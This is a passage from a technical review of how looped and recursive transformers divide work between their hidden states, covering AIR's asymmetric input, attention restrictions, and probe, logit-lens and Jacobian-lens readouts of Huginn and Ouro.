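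Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two networks with a single one, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The low-level update takes the puzzle as one of its inputs and the high-level update doesn't, so the input indicates which job to do. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, the single network solved 87.4 percent, while two separate networks with twice the parameters solved 82.4 percent. These models mixed information between cells with a simpler method than attention, so the result doesn't show how a shared attention block would behave.

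Shen and colleagues call their version Asymmetric Input Recurrence (AIR). One block $f$ of four transformer layers performs both updates:

$$\text{L-update: } z_L \leftarrow f(z_L + z_H + e), \qquad \text{H-update: } z_H \leftarrow f(z_H + z_L) ,$$

where $e$ is the encoded puzzle. A cycle runs the updates in the order L, L, H, L, L, H, and the model runs up to 16 cycles, or 96 passes through the block. The output head reads the answer from $z_H$, and training scores only that answer.

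To save memory, AIR follows HRM and computes gradients through only the last L-update and the last H-update of each cycle during training. This shortcut probably lowers accuracy a lot. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used it in TRM, the share of puzzles solved fell from 87.4 to 56.5 percent. With half of HRM's parameters, AIR solves 60.0 percent, slightly more than the 55.0 percent published for HRM.

### Why the input matters

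Both updates start from the sum $z_L + z_H$, which is the same in either order. If both also received the puzzle, the block would apply the same function to the same kind of input every time, and only the schedule would determine which state the result replaces.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where this leads. Suppose both updates receive $e$ and the two states settle at $z_L^*$ and $z_H^*$. Then

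$$z_L^* = f(z_L^* + z_H^* + e) = z_H^* .$$

With symmetric input, the two states settle at the same value, so the second is redundant. If only the L-update receives $e$, the states settle at $f(s + e)$ and $f(s)$, where $s$ is their sum, and these can differ. Real states may never settle completely, but the calculation suggests that a two-state model with symmetric input should perform much like a one-state model.

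### What the two states decode to

Shen and colleagues applied the output head to both states after every update. $z_H$ always decoded to a complete answer, even when that answer was wrong. $z_L$ left some cells undecided (a blank in Sudoku, a padding symbol in mazes), and the undecided cells changed from one update to the next. In the published Sudoku example, $z_H$ fills the whole grid but puts two 4s in one row. $z_L$ has a 2 in place of one of them and leaves several other cells blank. All five training runs on each task showed the same kind of difference between the two states.

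Some of this follows from the training. A solved Sudoku has no blanks, so training penalises any blank that the head reads from $z_H$. The head was never trained to read $z_L$, so a blank there might mean that the model hasn't settled on a digit, or only that the head can't decode the state. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) similarly argues that because TRM's training scores only $z_H$, it pushes $z_H$ towards valid answers and leaves $z_L$ free to serve as a scratchpad.

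Scoring only $z_H$ can't fully explain the undecided cells in $z_L$, though. They disappeared in a symmetric control where both updates received the puzzle and training still scored only $z_H$. This fits the calculation above, because a head trained on one state can decode the other if the two are nearly identical.

### Which signals help

Shen and colleagues then varied how many copies of the puzzle each update received and tried other ways of marking the updates. Each number below is an average over five training runs.

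| Version | Sudoku puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Unequal input to L and H (six versions) | 58.6 to 60.0 |
| Equal input to both (two versions) | 50.9 and 52.1 |
| Equal input, plus a marker vector added to every token | 50.9 |
| Equal input, plus a marker token that stays in the sequence | 55.3 |
| Equal input, plus a marker token removed after each update | 58.2 |
| One state, with input only at the L-updates | 51.1 |

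Which update received the puzzle made little difference. Giving it only to the H-updates worked about as well (58.7 percent), as did giving two copies to L and one to H (58.6 percent). On Sudoku, all 12 comparisons between an unequal and an equal version were statistically significant. On mazes, the unequal versions averaged 73.1 percent and the equal ones 69.9 percent, but only one of the 12 comparisons was significant.

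The one-state version solved about as many puzzles as the symmetric two-state versions, as the calculation suggested. Its updates alternate between having the puzzle and not having it, as AIR's do, but they all overwrite the same state. Distinguishable updates therefore aren't enough to raise accuracy, and the model also seems to need a separate place to store each result. Jolicoeur-Martineau found a similar gap in TRM, where carrying forward a single state cut accuracy from 87.4 to 71.9 percent.

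The marker results are harder to explain. Adding a learned vector to every token should be enough to identify the update, yet it didn't help. Shen and colleagues suggest that the vector mixes with each token's content, while a separate marker token has its own position that attention can read without that mixing. This is plausible, but a network could also learn to keep the vector separate by reserving one direction of the hidden state for it. AIR also receives the puzzle by addition, although the vector added for the puzzle differs from cell to cell. Perhaps the block could have used the added marker, but training with shortened gradients didn't find a way to do so.

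The marker token that stayed in the sequence gradually picked up information about the individual puzzle, so it no longer served as a clean label. Accuracy with this token also varied too much between runs (a standard deviation of 5.5 points) to tell whether removing it is better.

These ablations measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about roles. The removable marker clearly helps the symmetric model, but Shen and colleagues don't report whether its states decode differently or its updates attend differently. The single-state model could have two kinds of update with different roles and still perform badly because the updates overwrite each other's results.

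### Where the two updates attend

Shen and colleagues used the neighbourhood measures described earlier to compute, for each blank Sudoku cell, how much more attention the L-update placed on the cell's 20 neighbours than the H-update did. They averaged this difference over heads and over eight cycles between the 2nd and the 15th, and analysed cells separately by whether the neighbourhood contained a violation (a digit in the current answer that clashes with another).

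| Layer | Extra L attention to neighbourhood, no violations nearby | Extra L attention to neighbourhood, violations nearby | Part of this on violating cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.017 | −0.018 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

L-updates attend more locally than H-updates in every layer, and their attention has lower entropy. The largest difference in neighbourhood mass is 0.244, which is about 47 percent of the H-update's mass. H-updates must therefore also put roughly half of their attention on the neighbourhood, although it makes up only a quarter of the grid, so they are global only relative to L-updates.

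The large differences also occur where there is least left to fix, and the gap near violations never exceeds 0.040. If L-updates mainly made local repairs, one might expect larger gaps near violations than elsewhere.

On mazes, L-updates are again more local in every layer. Shen and colleagues report the difference per cell. Multiplying it by the 24 cells of the surrounding 5 × 5 window gives about 0.31 more attention in the last layer and 0.03 to 0.11 more in the others. Here the gap is about as large near errors as elsewhere.

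This difference is unlikely to be a side effect of the model settling, because such effects should fade after a few loops. In AIR, the two kinds of update alternate, and the gap between them remains in cycle 15 in the cases that Shen and colleagues track over time.

The cause of the difference is less clear. L-updates receive the puzzle, but they also run twice as often and write to the state that training doesn't score. The version that gives the puzzle only to the H-updates could separate these explanations. If the puzzle makes attention local, the H-updates should be the local ones in that version. Shen and colleagues trained it but report attention only for the default model, so we also don't know whether the difference in attention disappears in the symmetric control, as the undecided cells do.

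### Attention to errors or attention to neighbours?

An update that attends more to the whole neighbourhood will also attend more to any violating cells inside it, so the last column of the table doesn't establish that L-updates attend specifically to violations, though they may. Suppose 4 of a cell's 20 neighbours are violating, and that L spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over the neighbourhood while H spreads 0.4. L then puts 0.12 on the violating cells and H puts 0.08, even though neither gives them more weight than the other neighbours.

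Shen and colleagues control for this by comparing attention per cell inside the same neighbourhood. Let $\Delta\rho_{V}$ be the L-update's average attention per violating neighbour minus the H-update's, and let $\Delta\rho_{N}$ be the same difference for the other neighbours. The control is

$$\Delta\rho_{V} - \Delta\rho_{N} .$$

In the example, L gives every neighbour 0.03 and H gives every neighbour 0.02. Both differences are 0.01, so the control is zero. If L had put 0.2 of its attention on the four violating cells and 0.4 on the other 16, the control would have been $(0.05 - 0.02) - (0.025 - 0.02) = 0.025$.

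On Sudoku, the control is near zero in the first two layers and positive in the last two (0.0025 and 0.0046). The correction is imperfect, because the control would also be positive if H already favoured violating cells and L simply scaled up H's attention to the whole neighbourhood. But that scaling would also increase attention to the other neighbours. In layer 4, the L-update's extra attention is 0.037 both for the whole neighbourhood and for the violating cells alone, so essentially all of the increase goes to violating cells.

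On mazes, the same control is near zero in every layer, so locality alone accounts for the L-updates' extra attention to errors. The difference from Sudoku fits the rules of the two puzzles, since a Sudoku cell can clash with any of 20 others and finding out which is useful, while a step on a path only has to connect to the squares beside it.

### Restricting what each update can read

To test whether these attention patterns matter, Shen and colleagues altered attention in every head and layer of the chosen update, using five trained models per task. They let each cell attend only to its neighbourhood, blocked attention to the neighbourhood, allowed attention only to a random set of as many cells, or forced attention to be uniform. Each cell could always attend to itself. On mazes, the neighbourhood was the 5 × 5 window.

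| Restriction | Sudoku solved (%) | Mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 ± 1.6 | 71.0 ± 6.3 |
| L confined to neighbourhood | 12.8 ± 13.8 | 1.6 ± 2.3 |
| L denied neighbourhood | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| L confined to random cells | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| L uniform | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| H confined to neighbourhood | 51.2 ± 4.0 | 55.4 ± 14.0 |
| H denied neighbourhood | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 7.2 |
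| H uniform | 36.9 ± 5.0 | 67.3 ± 7.8 |

On Sudoku, the results don't match the labels "local" and "global". The H-update, labelled global, does almost as well when it can read only the neighbourhood, and fails almost completely when it can't read those cells. The L-update, labelled local, also needs its neighbourhood, but restricting it to those cells lowers its score by more than 40 points. The attention statistics showed which update was more local, but not which cells each update needed.

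Mazes fit the labels better. Blocking the neighbourhood hardly affects the H-updates, but confining them to it causes a 15.6-point drop. That drop is uncertain because its p-value of 0.033 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. The H-updates also do nearly as well with uniform attention, so any gain from distant squares doesn't seem to depend on choosing carefully among them.

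The test also restricts all four L-updates in each cycle but only one of the two H-updates. Shen and colleagues left the final H-update of every cycle unrestricted because the output head reads the answer from the last H-update. This difference alone may explain part of the greater damage from restricting L, and restricting only half of the L-updates would be a fairer comparison. The unrestricted H-update can also still read the whole grid, so the 51.2 percent doesn't show that H could do without distant cells altogether. The contrast between 51.2 and 0.8 percent is more reliable, since both tests restrict the same H-updates.

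Confining attention to the neighbourhood doesn't cut a Sudoku cell off from the rest of the grid, either. Any two cells have a common neighbour (the cell in the first one's row and the second one's column, for instance), so information can cross the grid in two layers. In a maze, a 5 × 5 window lets information move at most two squares per layer, or eight squares in one update, on a grid 30 squares wide. That could explain why confining H hurts more on mazes. (In both tasks, a few extra tokens at the start of the sequence remained readable and could carry some information further.)

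But then it is puzzling that confining the L-updates hurts Sudoku performance so much. The L-updates may depend on reading particular distant cells directly, or the restriction may produce hidden states unlike any from training, which the block handles badly. The drop also varies enormously between training runs.

Two further measurements suggest that the L-updates help keep the answers consistent with the rules of Sudoku. Forcing uniform attention in L made the answers less accurate and also raised the number of rule violations per wrong cell from 0.84 to 1.41. Doing the same to H left the ratio near its normal level, at 0.91, though it varied widely between runs.

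On mazes, Shen and colleagues also compared local L-updates and uniform H-updates with the reverse assignment. Local L-updates with uniform H-updates kept more individual squares correct (92.0 against 87.8 percent), which they take as support for a division of labour. But restricting only L, to local or uniform updates, gives almost the same two numbers (93.8 and 87.9 percent), so the comparison adds little evidence about H's role.

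### What happened when one state stopped changing

In another test, Shen and colleagues froze one state, let the other keep updating, and counted how often the decoded cells changed. They conclude that the states depend on each other in ways that vary with the task and the training run. Some of the results have a simpler explanation.

| Task | Changes in $z_H$ normally (three runs) | Changes in $z_H$ with $z_L$ frozen |
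|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (81 cells) | 250, 242, 258 | 243, 162, 2,349 |
| Maze (900 cells) | 899, 820, 897 | 3,600, 900, 2,700 |

All six numbers in the last column are multiples of the number of cells in the grid, as we would expect if every cell changed at the same time. AIR's design explains why they would. The H-updates receive the puzzle only through $z_L$, and both states start with the same fixed vector in every cell. If $z_L$ stays frozen at its starting value, $z_H$ gets no information about the puzzle, and all its cells remain identical. The differences between runs then reflect only how often one meaningless vector happened to decode to a new symbol. Shen and colleagues suggest that the maze model keeps finding detours around the frozen state, but it can't do that here because it has no information about the maze.

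Freezing $z_H$ is more informative than freezing $z_L$, because the L-updates still receive the puzzle. On Sudoku, it cut the changes in $z_L$ in all three runs, from an average of 1,258 to 240, so much of the revision in $z_L$ seems to be a response to new proposals in $z_H$. On mazes, it increased the changes in every run, though the size of the increase ranged from about 1,100 to 9,500. Freezing either state inevitably cut accuracy to zero, because the answer comes from $z_H$, which was either frozen or cut off from the puzzle.

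Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran a better version of this test on HRM, where the two states have separate networks. They froze each state only after the first of 16 rounds, when both already contained information about the puzzle. On Sudoku, freezing $z_H$ lowered cell accuracy by 9.1 points and freezing $z_L$ barely lowered it, which suggests that $z_H$ holds the developing solution.

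The maze experiment replaced one state with the same state from a different maze. Replacing $z_L$ from the fourth step onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing $z_H$ did little until the final step. The route therefore seems to develop mainly in $z_L$. Even with separate networks, the roles depend on the task, so we shouldn't expect the names "high-level" and "low-level" to describe them reliably.

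### Is a second state necessary?

Rodrigues and Kang also found that a recurrent transformer with only one state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level network and its state and got similar performance. These results seem to conflict with AIR, where removing the second state lowered the score by about nine points.

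Block size may explain the disagreement. The single-state alternatives to HRM had eight layers, as many as HRM's two networks together, while the single-state version of AIR kept only four. A second state might partly make up for a smaller block. In that case, AIR's results would show that one block can learn two roles, but not that a larger model would benefit from them.

The evidence from AIR also covers only two kinds of grid puzzle, a four-layer block and the shortened training gradient. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar two-state schedule in a language model with 730 million parameters. The two-state version scored more than a point higher than the single-state version on three benchmarks and more than a point lower on three others. The largest change was a drop from 29.2 to 22.0 percent on competition mathematics. But both updates received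 the input, as in AIR's symmetric control, the condition in which a second state helped least on Sudoku. A language model whose updates receive unequal input would be a more direct test.

Huang and colleagues found better evidence of useful differences between loops in a larger model with a single state and no marker. Each layer in the loop sends a token to two of 25 feed-forward networks, called experts, and the choice varied from loop to loop. When the researchers made loops 2 to 8 reuse the experts chosen in loop 1, accuracy fell on all six tasks tested, so the loops benefit from using different experts. This doesn't require a separate rule for each loop, because one fixed rule would also choose different experts as the hidden state changed.

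Other language models receive the step directly. In *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026), each loop receives its position in the run and the size of its step, which rescale the block's normalisation and the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers. With three layers looped eight times, the model reached a perplexity of 10.28, against 10.91 for a plain looped model and 10.38 for one that received only the loop number. Knowing the step seems to improve prediction, but the paper's analysis of the hidden states, which Ciccone and colleagues describe as correlational, doesn't establish what each loop does. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), by contrast, adding a learned vector for each loop didn't change the main pattern of results, and accuracy on unfamiliar problems still improved up to about 36 loops.

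## What have trained probes and readouts found in the states between loops?

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what the model has computed so far. Researchers have decoded the hidden state in three ways to find that out.

One method is to train a separate probe at each loop. Rising accuracy across loops shows when a property becomes easy to extract. But each probe learns its own way of extracting the property, so equal accuracy at loops 2 and 4 doesn't mean that the two states store it in the same form.

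Researchers can also train a probe at loop $t$ and test it, unchanged, at loop $s$. Repeating this for every pair of loops gives a grid of accuracies, with the diagonal showing how each probe performs at the loop where it was trained. High accuracy off the diagonal shows that the same direction in the hidden state encodes the property at both loops.

The logit lens, the remaining option, applies the model's own output head to states from before the last loop. It ranks all tokens, so it can reveal content that nobody thought to probe for. How much its output means depends on the model. Ouro's training scores a prediction after every loop, so its output head has learned to decode those states, and Zhu and colleagues call the decoded text a "faithful snapshot" of what the model represents. Huginn's output head normally receives states that have passed through two further layers, so nonsense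 from an earlier state may only mean that the state is in a format the head can't use.

### When a transferred probe fails

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and the property $y$ is either 1 or −1. At loop 1 the state is $(y, 0)$, and at loop 3 it is $(0, y)$. A probe trained at loop 1 learns to use the first coordinate, which is always 0 at loop 3, so it does no better than chance there. The state still contains $y$, and a new probe trained at loop 3 would be perfectly accurate. If the state at loop 3 were $(0, 0)$ instead, both probes would do no better than chance. To interpret a failed transfer, we therefore need the accuracy of a probe trained at the loop where the transfer failed.

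Probes can also fail to transfer between the layers of an ordinary transformer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on layers 1 to 3 of a puzzle-solving model failed at every later layer, while probes trained on layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly throughout that range. The paper concludes that the early layers lack the representation, but transfer would also fail if the early layers stored the same content in a different direction.

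A model can change the direction in which it encodes information without losing that information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes stopped working after a model had trained further. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from one version's hidden states to the other's, fitted without labels, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. Researchers could fit the same kind of map between the hidden states of two loops.

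A probe can also transfer badly because the signal was weak where it was trained. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained linear probes on a version of Ouro-2.6B to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probe chose correctly 40 percent of the time in loop 1 (chance was 28 percent), 56 percent in loop 2 and 63 percent in loop 3. Probes trained at loop 4 worked at loop 1 almost as well as the probes trained there, with a gap of at most 2 points at layers 16 and 24 and 5 points at layer 8, so the direction that encodes answer quality is largely the same in both loops. Probes trained at loop 1 fell 11 to 21 points short when tested at loop 4. Kirin attributes this to the faint signal in loop 1, which makes a probe trained there estimate the direction poorly. Testing only from early to late loops would have suggested that the two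 loops store answer quality differently.

Kirin's probe scores the difference between the states for two answers, so anything a loop adds equally to both cancels out. This avoids a problem with fixed-threshold probes, which could fail at a later loop just because the average state had shifted.

### Linear regression, loop by loop

An early study with separate probes used a task whose solution is known exactly. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a single looped layer to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each example pairs an input of 20 numbers with an output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The weights $w$ are new in every prompt, and the model has to predict the output for one more input. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs, the least-squares solution is

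$$w_{\text{ols}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Gradient descent approaches this solution by repeating one update:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(X^\top y - X^\top X w) .$$

Yang and colleagues probed for $w_{\text{ols}}$ and for $X^\top y$, which the update needs at every step. They trained a separate probe for each combination of loop and number of examples. Each probe took a learned weighted average over the tokens and passed it to a small two-layer network. In the looped model, the probes' error for both quantities kept falling from loop to loop. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the error was lowest around layer 10 and then rose.

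Repeating one operation would produce such a steady fall, as in the Newton example, so these probes give no evidence that the loops have different roles. They also don't identify the operation, because any method that gradually approaches the solution would produce a similar curve.

As a control, Yang and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which all 20 weights were 1, then tested them on prompts with random weights. These probes could learn about the inputs, but their training didn't require them to recover $w$. The real probes had lower error than the best control, but this is a weak test for $w_{\text{ols}}$. With at least 20 noise-free examples, $w_{\text{ols}}$ equals $w$, so a control probe can score perfectly in training by always outputting 1. Because the random weights have mean 0 and variance 1, that output has an expected squared error of 2 per weight in testing, while always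 outputting 0 would have an error of 1.

### Two lenses on Huginn's arithmetic

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step calculation in Huginn. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) * 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran 16 loops. They decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which first passes the state through the coda, the two layers after the loop.

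The two lenses gave nearly opposite results. The logit lens produced mostly digits after the first three layers of the loop, but words like "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth. With the coda lens, almost none of the top tokens were numerical after the first two layers, but nearly all were after the fourth.

Huginn's design probably explains this. The coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output and has been trained to translate it, so the output head doesn't need to be able to decode that output directly. The coda hasn't been trained on the outputs of the other three layers. Lu and colleagues also point out that the fourth layer's output feeds both the coda and the next loop, which may require an unusual format. The rank of Huginn's eventual answer rises and falls in every loop under both lenses, but these swings largely reflect how well each lens suits each layer.

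To look for intermediate results, Lu and colleagues took the best layer for each lens and 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, a model that worked in steps should show the 6 before the 7. Instead, both digits rose quickly in the ranking over the first few loops, and on average the final answer stayed ahead. (On most questions the two changed places around loop 6, which remains unexplained.)

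The result is harder to interpret because the comparison token was "the". Huginn presumably gives digits a higher probability than words at this point, so almost any digit should outrank "the". An unrelated digit would have been a better baseline. Huginn may also be able to compute sums this small without an intermediate step. Still, more loops helped little on harder problems. On GSM8K without written working, Huginn solved 3.1 percent of problems with 4 loops and 4.9 percent with 32, and it did not improve further with up to 256 loops. With written working, it solved 24.9 percent.

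### Translating a state before decoding it

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, deal with the format problem by translating each state before they apply the output head. Their method, which Gurnee and colleagues developed for ordinary transformers, uses the average Jacobian between a source virtual layer $v$ and a later target $u$:

$$J_{v \to u} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \text{head}(J_{v \to u}\, h_v) .$$

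Each entry of the matrix gives the effect of a small change in one number of the source state on one number of the target state, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Nobody has to choose a property to look for or supply labels. But the average is useful only if roughly the same linear map applies to different texts, because the effects cancel when the relation between the two states depends heavily on the text.

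Wang and Reid applied the lens to Ouro-2.6B (48 layers, looped 4 times), Huginn with 16 loops, and Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer.

### Ouro rebuilds its content in every loop

With Ouro's final state as the target, the lens produced only punctuation for loops 1 to 3. When Wang and Reid instead used the end of each loop as its target, meaningful words appeared in those loops. On the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens produced words like "boots" and "footwear" in the middle layers of loop 1. "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, appeared in loop 2 and remained in loops 3 and 4.

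How early the answer appeared depended on the question. For an easy question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was already the top token at the end of loop 1, while the answer to 47 + 38 did not settle in the middle layers until loop 4. The prompts were few and hand-picked, but they suggest that loop 2 has no fixed role, such as identifying the country.

Wang and Reid then tested whether a linear map could carry the concept "Italy" from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. The concept could be decoded at both points, but not after the mapping. Distance doesn't explain the failure, because in Qwen a concept could still be decoded after a mapping across 39 layers, even though the mapped state as a whole resembled its target less than in Ouro (a cosine similarity of 0.19, against 0.31 to 0.45).

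Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's loops ending in word-like states. When the output head was applied directly to the states, its top token matched the model's actual next token 64 to 71 percent of the time at the ends of loops, but only 1 to 7 percent of the time in the middle. The conversion back at the start of the next loop is nonlinear, and it also explained the dip in Ouro's logit-lens accuracy. They conclude that Ouro loses the concept at the boundary between loops and derives it again in the next loop.

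The failed mapping is only limited evidence of a loss. Ouro has no input injection, so loop 3 can use only the states that loop 2 outputs. Those states must contain enough information to recover "Italy", but that information could be a trace of the concept or just the words of the riddle. In either case, a linear map would fail if the conversion depended on the text.

### Huginn recomputes its content from the input

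In Huginn, each lens worked only for states within about two loops of its target. On a question about the country famous for sushi, the lens targeting loop 4 ranked the answer, "Tokyo", as the top token in loops 2 and 3. The lens targeting loop 8 did so in loop 7, and the lens targeting loop 12 did so in loops 10 and 11. These readouts show that the answer remains available from loop 2 or 3 to the end.

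The choice of targets also created a false trend. With four unevenly spaced targets, Huginn seemed to accumulate decodable concepts from loop to loop, because the later loops were closer to their targets. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every loop, the number of decodable concepts levelled off after the first few loops.

"Tokyo" persists because Huginn receives the encoded input again at every loop. When Wang and Reid removed the input from loop 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and soon after to chance level. Removing the input could simply have broken the model, since Huginn never ran without it in training. A second test avoided this problem by swapping in the input from a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn then gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when only the last four loops received the new input.

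That result shows that the last four loops could redo the work needed for the new answer. This counts against a specialisation in which early loops work out the answer and late loops only refine it, because a change this late should then have left the old answer in place. However, the prompts were nearly identical, so the new answer may have needed only part of the original computation.

### What happened when Wang and Reid changed the concepts

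The lens also gives a direction in the hidden state for each word, and Wang and Reid used these directions to intervene on the state. In one experiment, they replaced an intermediate concept with another of the same kind and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing Italy with Japan, for instance, should change the currency. In others, they removed either the concept's direction or the ten word directions that best reconstructed the state. In Huginn, they intervened in up to three windows, each consisting of the loops just before one lens's target.

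| Model and place of intervention | Answer follows the swapped concept (%) | Answer survives removal of one direction (%) | Answer survives removal of ten directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 38 | 71 | 0 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 21 | 100 | 14 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 25 | 76 | 0 |
| Huginn, all three windows | 13 | 61 | 4 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 3 | 100 | 96 |
| Huginn, last window only | 13 | 61 | 0 |

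Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer, and removing ten random word directions left about 90 percent of answers intact.

Swaps in Ouro worked best when Wang and Reid maintained them through all the remaining loops. Swaps in a single loop succeeded about equally often (21, 29 and 25 percent for loops 2, 3 and 4), but those at loops 2 and 4 failed for different reasons. In failed trials at loop 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the loop, then fell to 44 as the later loops restored the original. At loop 4, the original answer was already in first place, and the swap raised the new one only to 11th. The swaps seem to have failed differently because the original answer was more settled by loop 4.

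Removing one direction from loop 2 changed no answers, but removing ten left only 14 percent of answers correct. Later loops can evidently replace one missing direction, so a test that removed only one would have missed how heavily they rely on what loop 2 passes on.

In Huginn, changing the last window had the same effect as changing all three, which fits with the model repeatedly recomputing its content from the input. Swaps had a low success rate partly because Huginn answered only 44 percent of these questions correctly to begin with.

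The two looped models, Huginn and Ouro, differed in another pair of experiments. When Wang and Reid swapped a word that Huginn was about to output for another, the replacement reached its top five tokens 98 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Ouro. But when they inserted a concept unrelated to the current computation and asked the model to report it, Ouro named it 31 percent of the time, while Huginn never did in 97 attempts. Qwen also failed. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training on predictions after every loop, though the three models differ in many other ways.

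### What the readouts leave out

A Jacobian lens can detect only content that influences its target. Wang and Reid note that anything a model holds for later but doesn't use for the next token would be missing from the readout. When they asked the models to bring a concept to mind, the concept scored no higher than unrelated ones. The models may have ignored the request, or the concept may have been present in a form the lens couldn't detect. Together, 50 word directions accounted for only about 22 percent of the variance in Ouro's states and 10 percent in Huginn's.

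The output head can also miss something as basic as the size of the hidden state, as Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show. Write the state as $su$, where $s$ is its size and $u$ its direction. Most output heads first rescale the state to a standard size, so they give the same prediction for every $s$. In many looped models, though, each layer rescales only a copy of the state and adds its result to the original. One loop then has roughly the form

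$$F(su) = su + b(u) ,$$

so the size carries over. If $s$ is very large, adding $b(u)$ barely changes the state's direction, and later loops have little effect on the prediction.

Sharma and Vu trained small language models with four loops and no rescaling between loops, and scored the prediction after every loop. These are the results for the models with 44 million parameters.

| Output head | Size of the state after loop 4 | Perplexity after 1 loop | Perplexity after 4 loops |
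|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales the state | 39,207 | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| Uses the state as it is | 44 | 5.14 | 4.94 |
| Rescales, with a training penalty on size | 17 | 5.22 | 5.00 |

In the first model, the readouts after loops 1 and 4 are about equally good, so the extra loops are wasted. The state nevertheless keeps growing, which shows that constant readouts don't establish a fixed point. Scoring every loop's prediction didn't prevent this growth. The growth also limits how far we can call an early readout a faithful snapshot.

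That the output head ignores the state's size matters less for Ouro, because Ouro rescales the state between loops and so its size doesn't reach the next loop. Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of Ouro-1.4B by factors from 0.1 to 10, and its predictions barely changed. In models that don't rescale the state between loops, a linear probe on the raw states could detect the size that the output head ignores.

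### How much progress does one loop make?

Early readouts are most informative when every intermediate result has a known correct value. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained small looped transformers on sequences in which each symbol stands for an operation, such as a rearrangement of four objects. At position $i$, the model has to give the combined result of the first $i$ operations. Zhang and colleagues decoded every position after every loop and recorded when each answer stopped changing:

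$$\tau(n, i) = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} = \hat{y}_i^{\,T} \text{ for all } t \ge k\} ,$$

where $n$ is the length of the sequence, $T$ is the number of loops and $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the answer decoded at position $i$ after loop $t$. If the model combined operations in parallel, the largest $\tau$ would grow with $\log n$. If it worked through them in order, it would grow in proportion to $n$.

The models that learned the task solved the sequence in order, with each loop extending the correctly solved part by a nearly constant number of positions. The number of loops used in training determined how many. Models trained with two loops per symbol advanced about half a position per loop, those with one loop per symbol advanced one, and those with one loop for every four symbols advanced four. When Zhang and colleagues took a model that advanced one position per loop and retrained it with fewer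 loops, it advanced two positions per loop. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used probes and found a similar stepwise advance on a graph-walking task.

To check that the readouts reflected the computation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position partway through a run. The damage spread only to later positions that the model had not yet solved.

Here the loops produce different content by repeating one kind of step. In a model that advances two positions per loop, loop 3 solves positions 5 and 6 and loop 5 solves positions 9 and 10. A probe for the answer at position 10 would do poorly through loop 4 and succeed at loop 5. It would succeed then because loop 5 is the one that reaches position 10, but the result could easily be mistaken for evidence that loop 5 has a special role.

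Zhang and colleagues also found that comparisons between late loops can miss such a computation entirely. They trained 64 models on two simpler tasks. All were perfect on sequences of the training length, but accuracy on longer ones ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Skipping a loop did no harm in any of the 50 models they could test, and the similarity of states or attention between loops was almost unrelated to a model's accuracy on longer sequences. The models had finished computing and settled before the last loop, so the late loops looked alike whatever the early ones had done.

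Wang and Reid found that Huginn's Jacobian maps for targets at loops 8 and 12 were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), which they take as evidence that the model runs one program repeatedly. But Huginn's state has largely settled by then, and loops that start from nearly the same state must have nearly the same Jacobian. In Ouro, too, the match was closest between loops 3 and 4, when most predictions have stopped changing. The comparison provides much less evidence about the first few loops, where "Italy" and "Tokyo" first appear.

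## What does a successful probe show about the computation?

Suppose a probe can recover some property $y$, such as the answer to a question, from the hidden state after loop 3 but not after loop 2. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, warns against concluding from results like this that loop 3 computes $y$.

The conclusion can be wrong for at least four reasons. The probe may have learned to compute $y$ by itself, or $y$ may have been available before loop 3. The probe may be reading something else that correlates with $y$. Even if the state encodes $y$, the network may never use it.

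### A loop counter that nothing reads

An invented example, which comes from none of the papers, shows how far apart decoding and computing can be. Suppose every loop adds the same vector $c$ to the hidden state, whatever that state is:

$$h_t = h_0 + t c .$$

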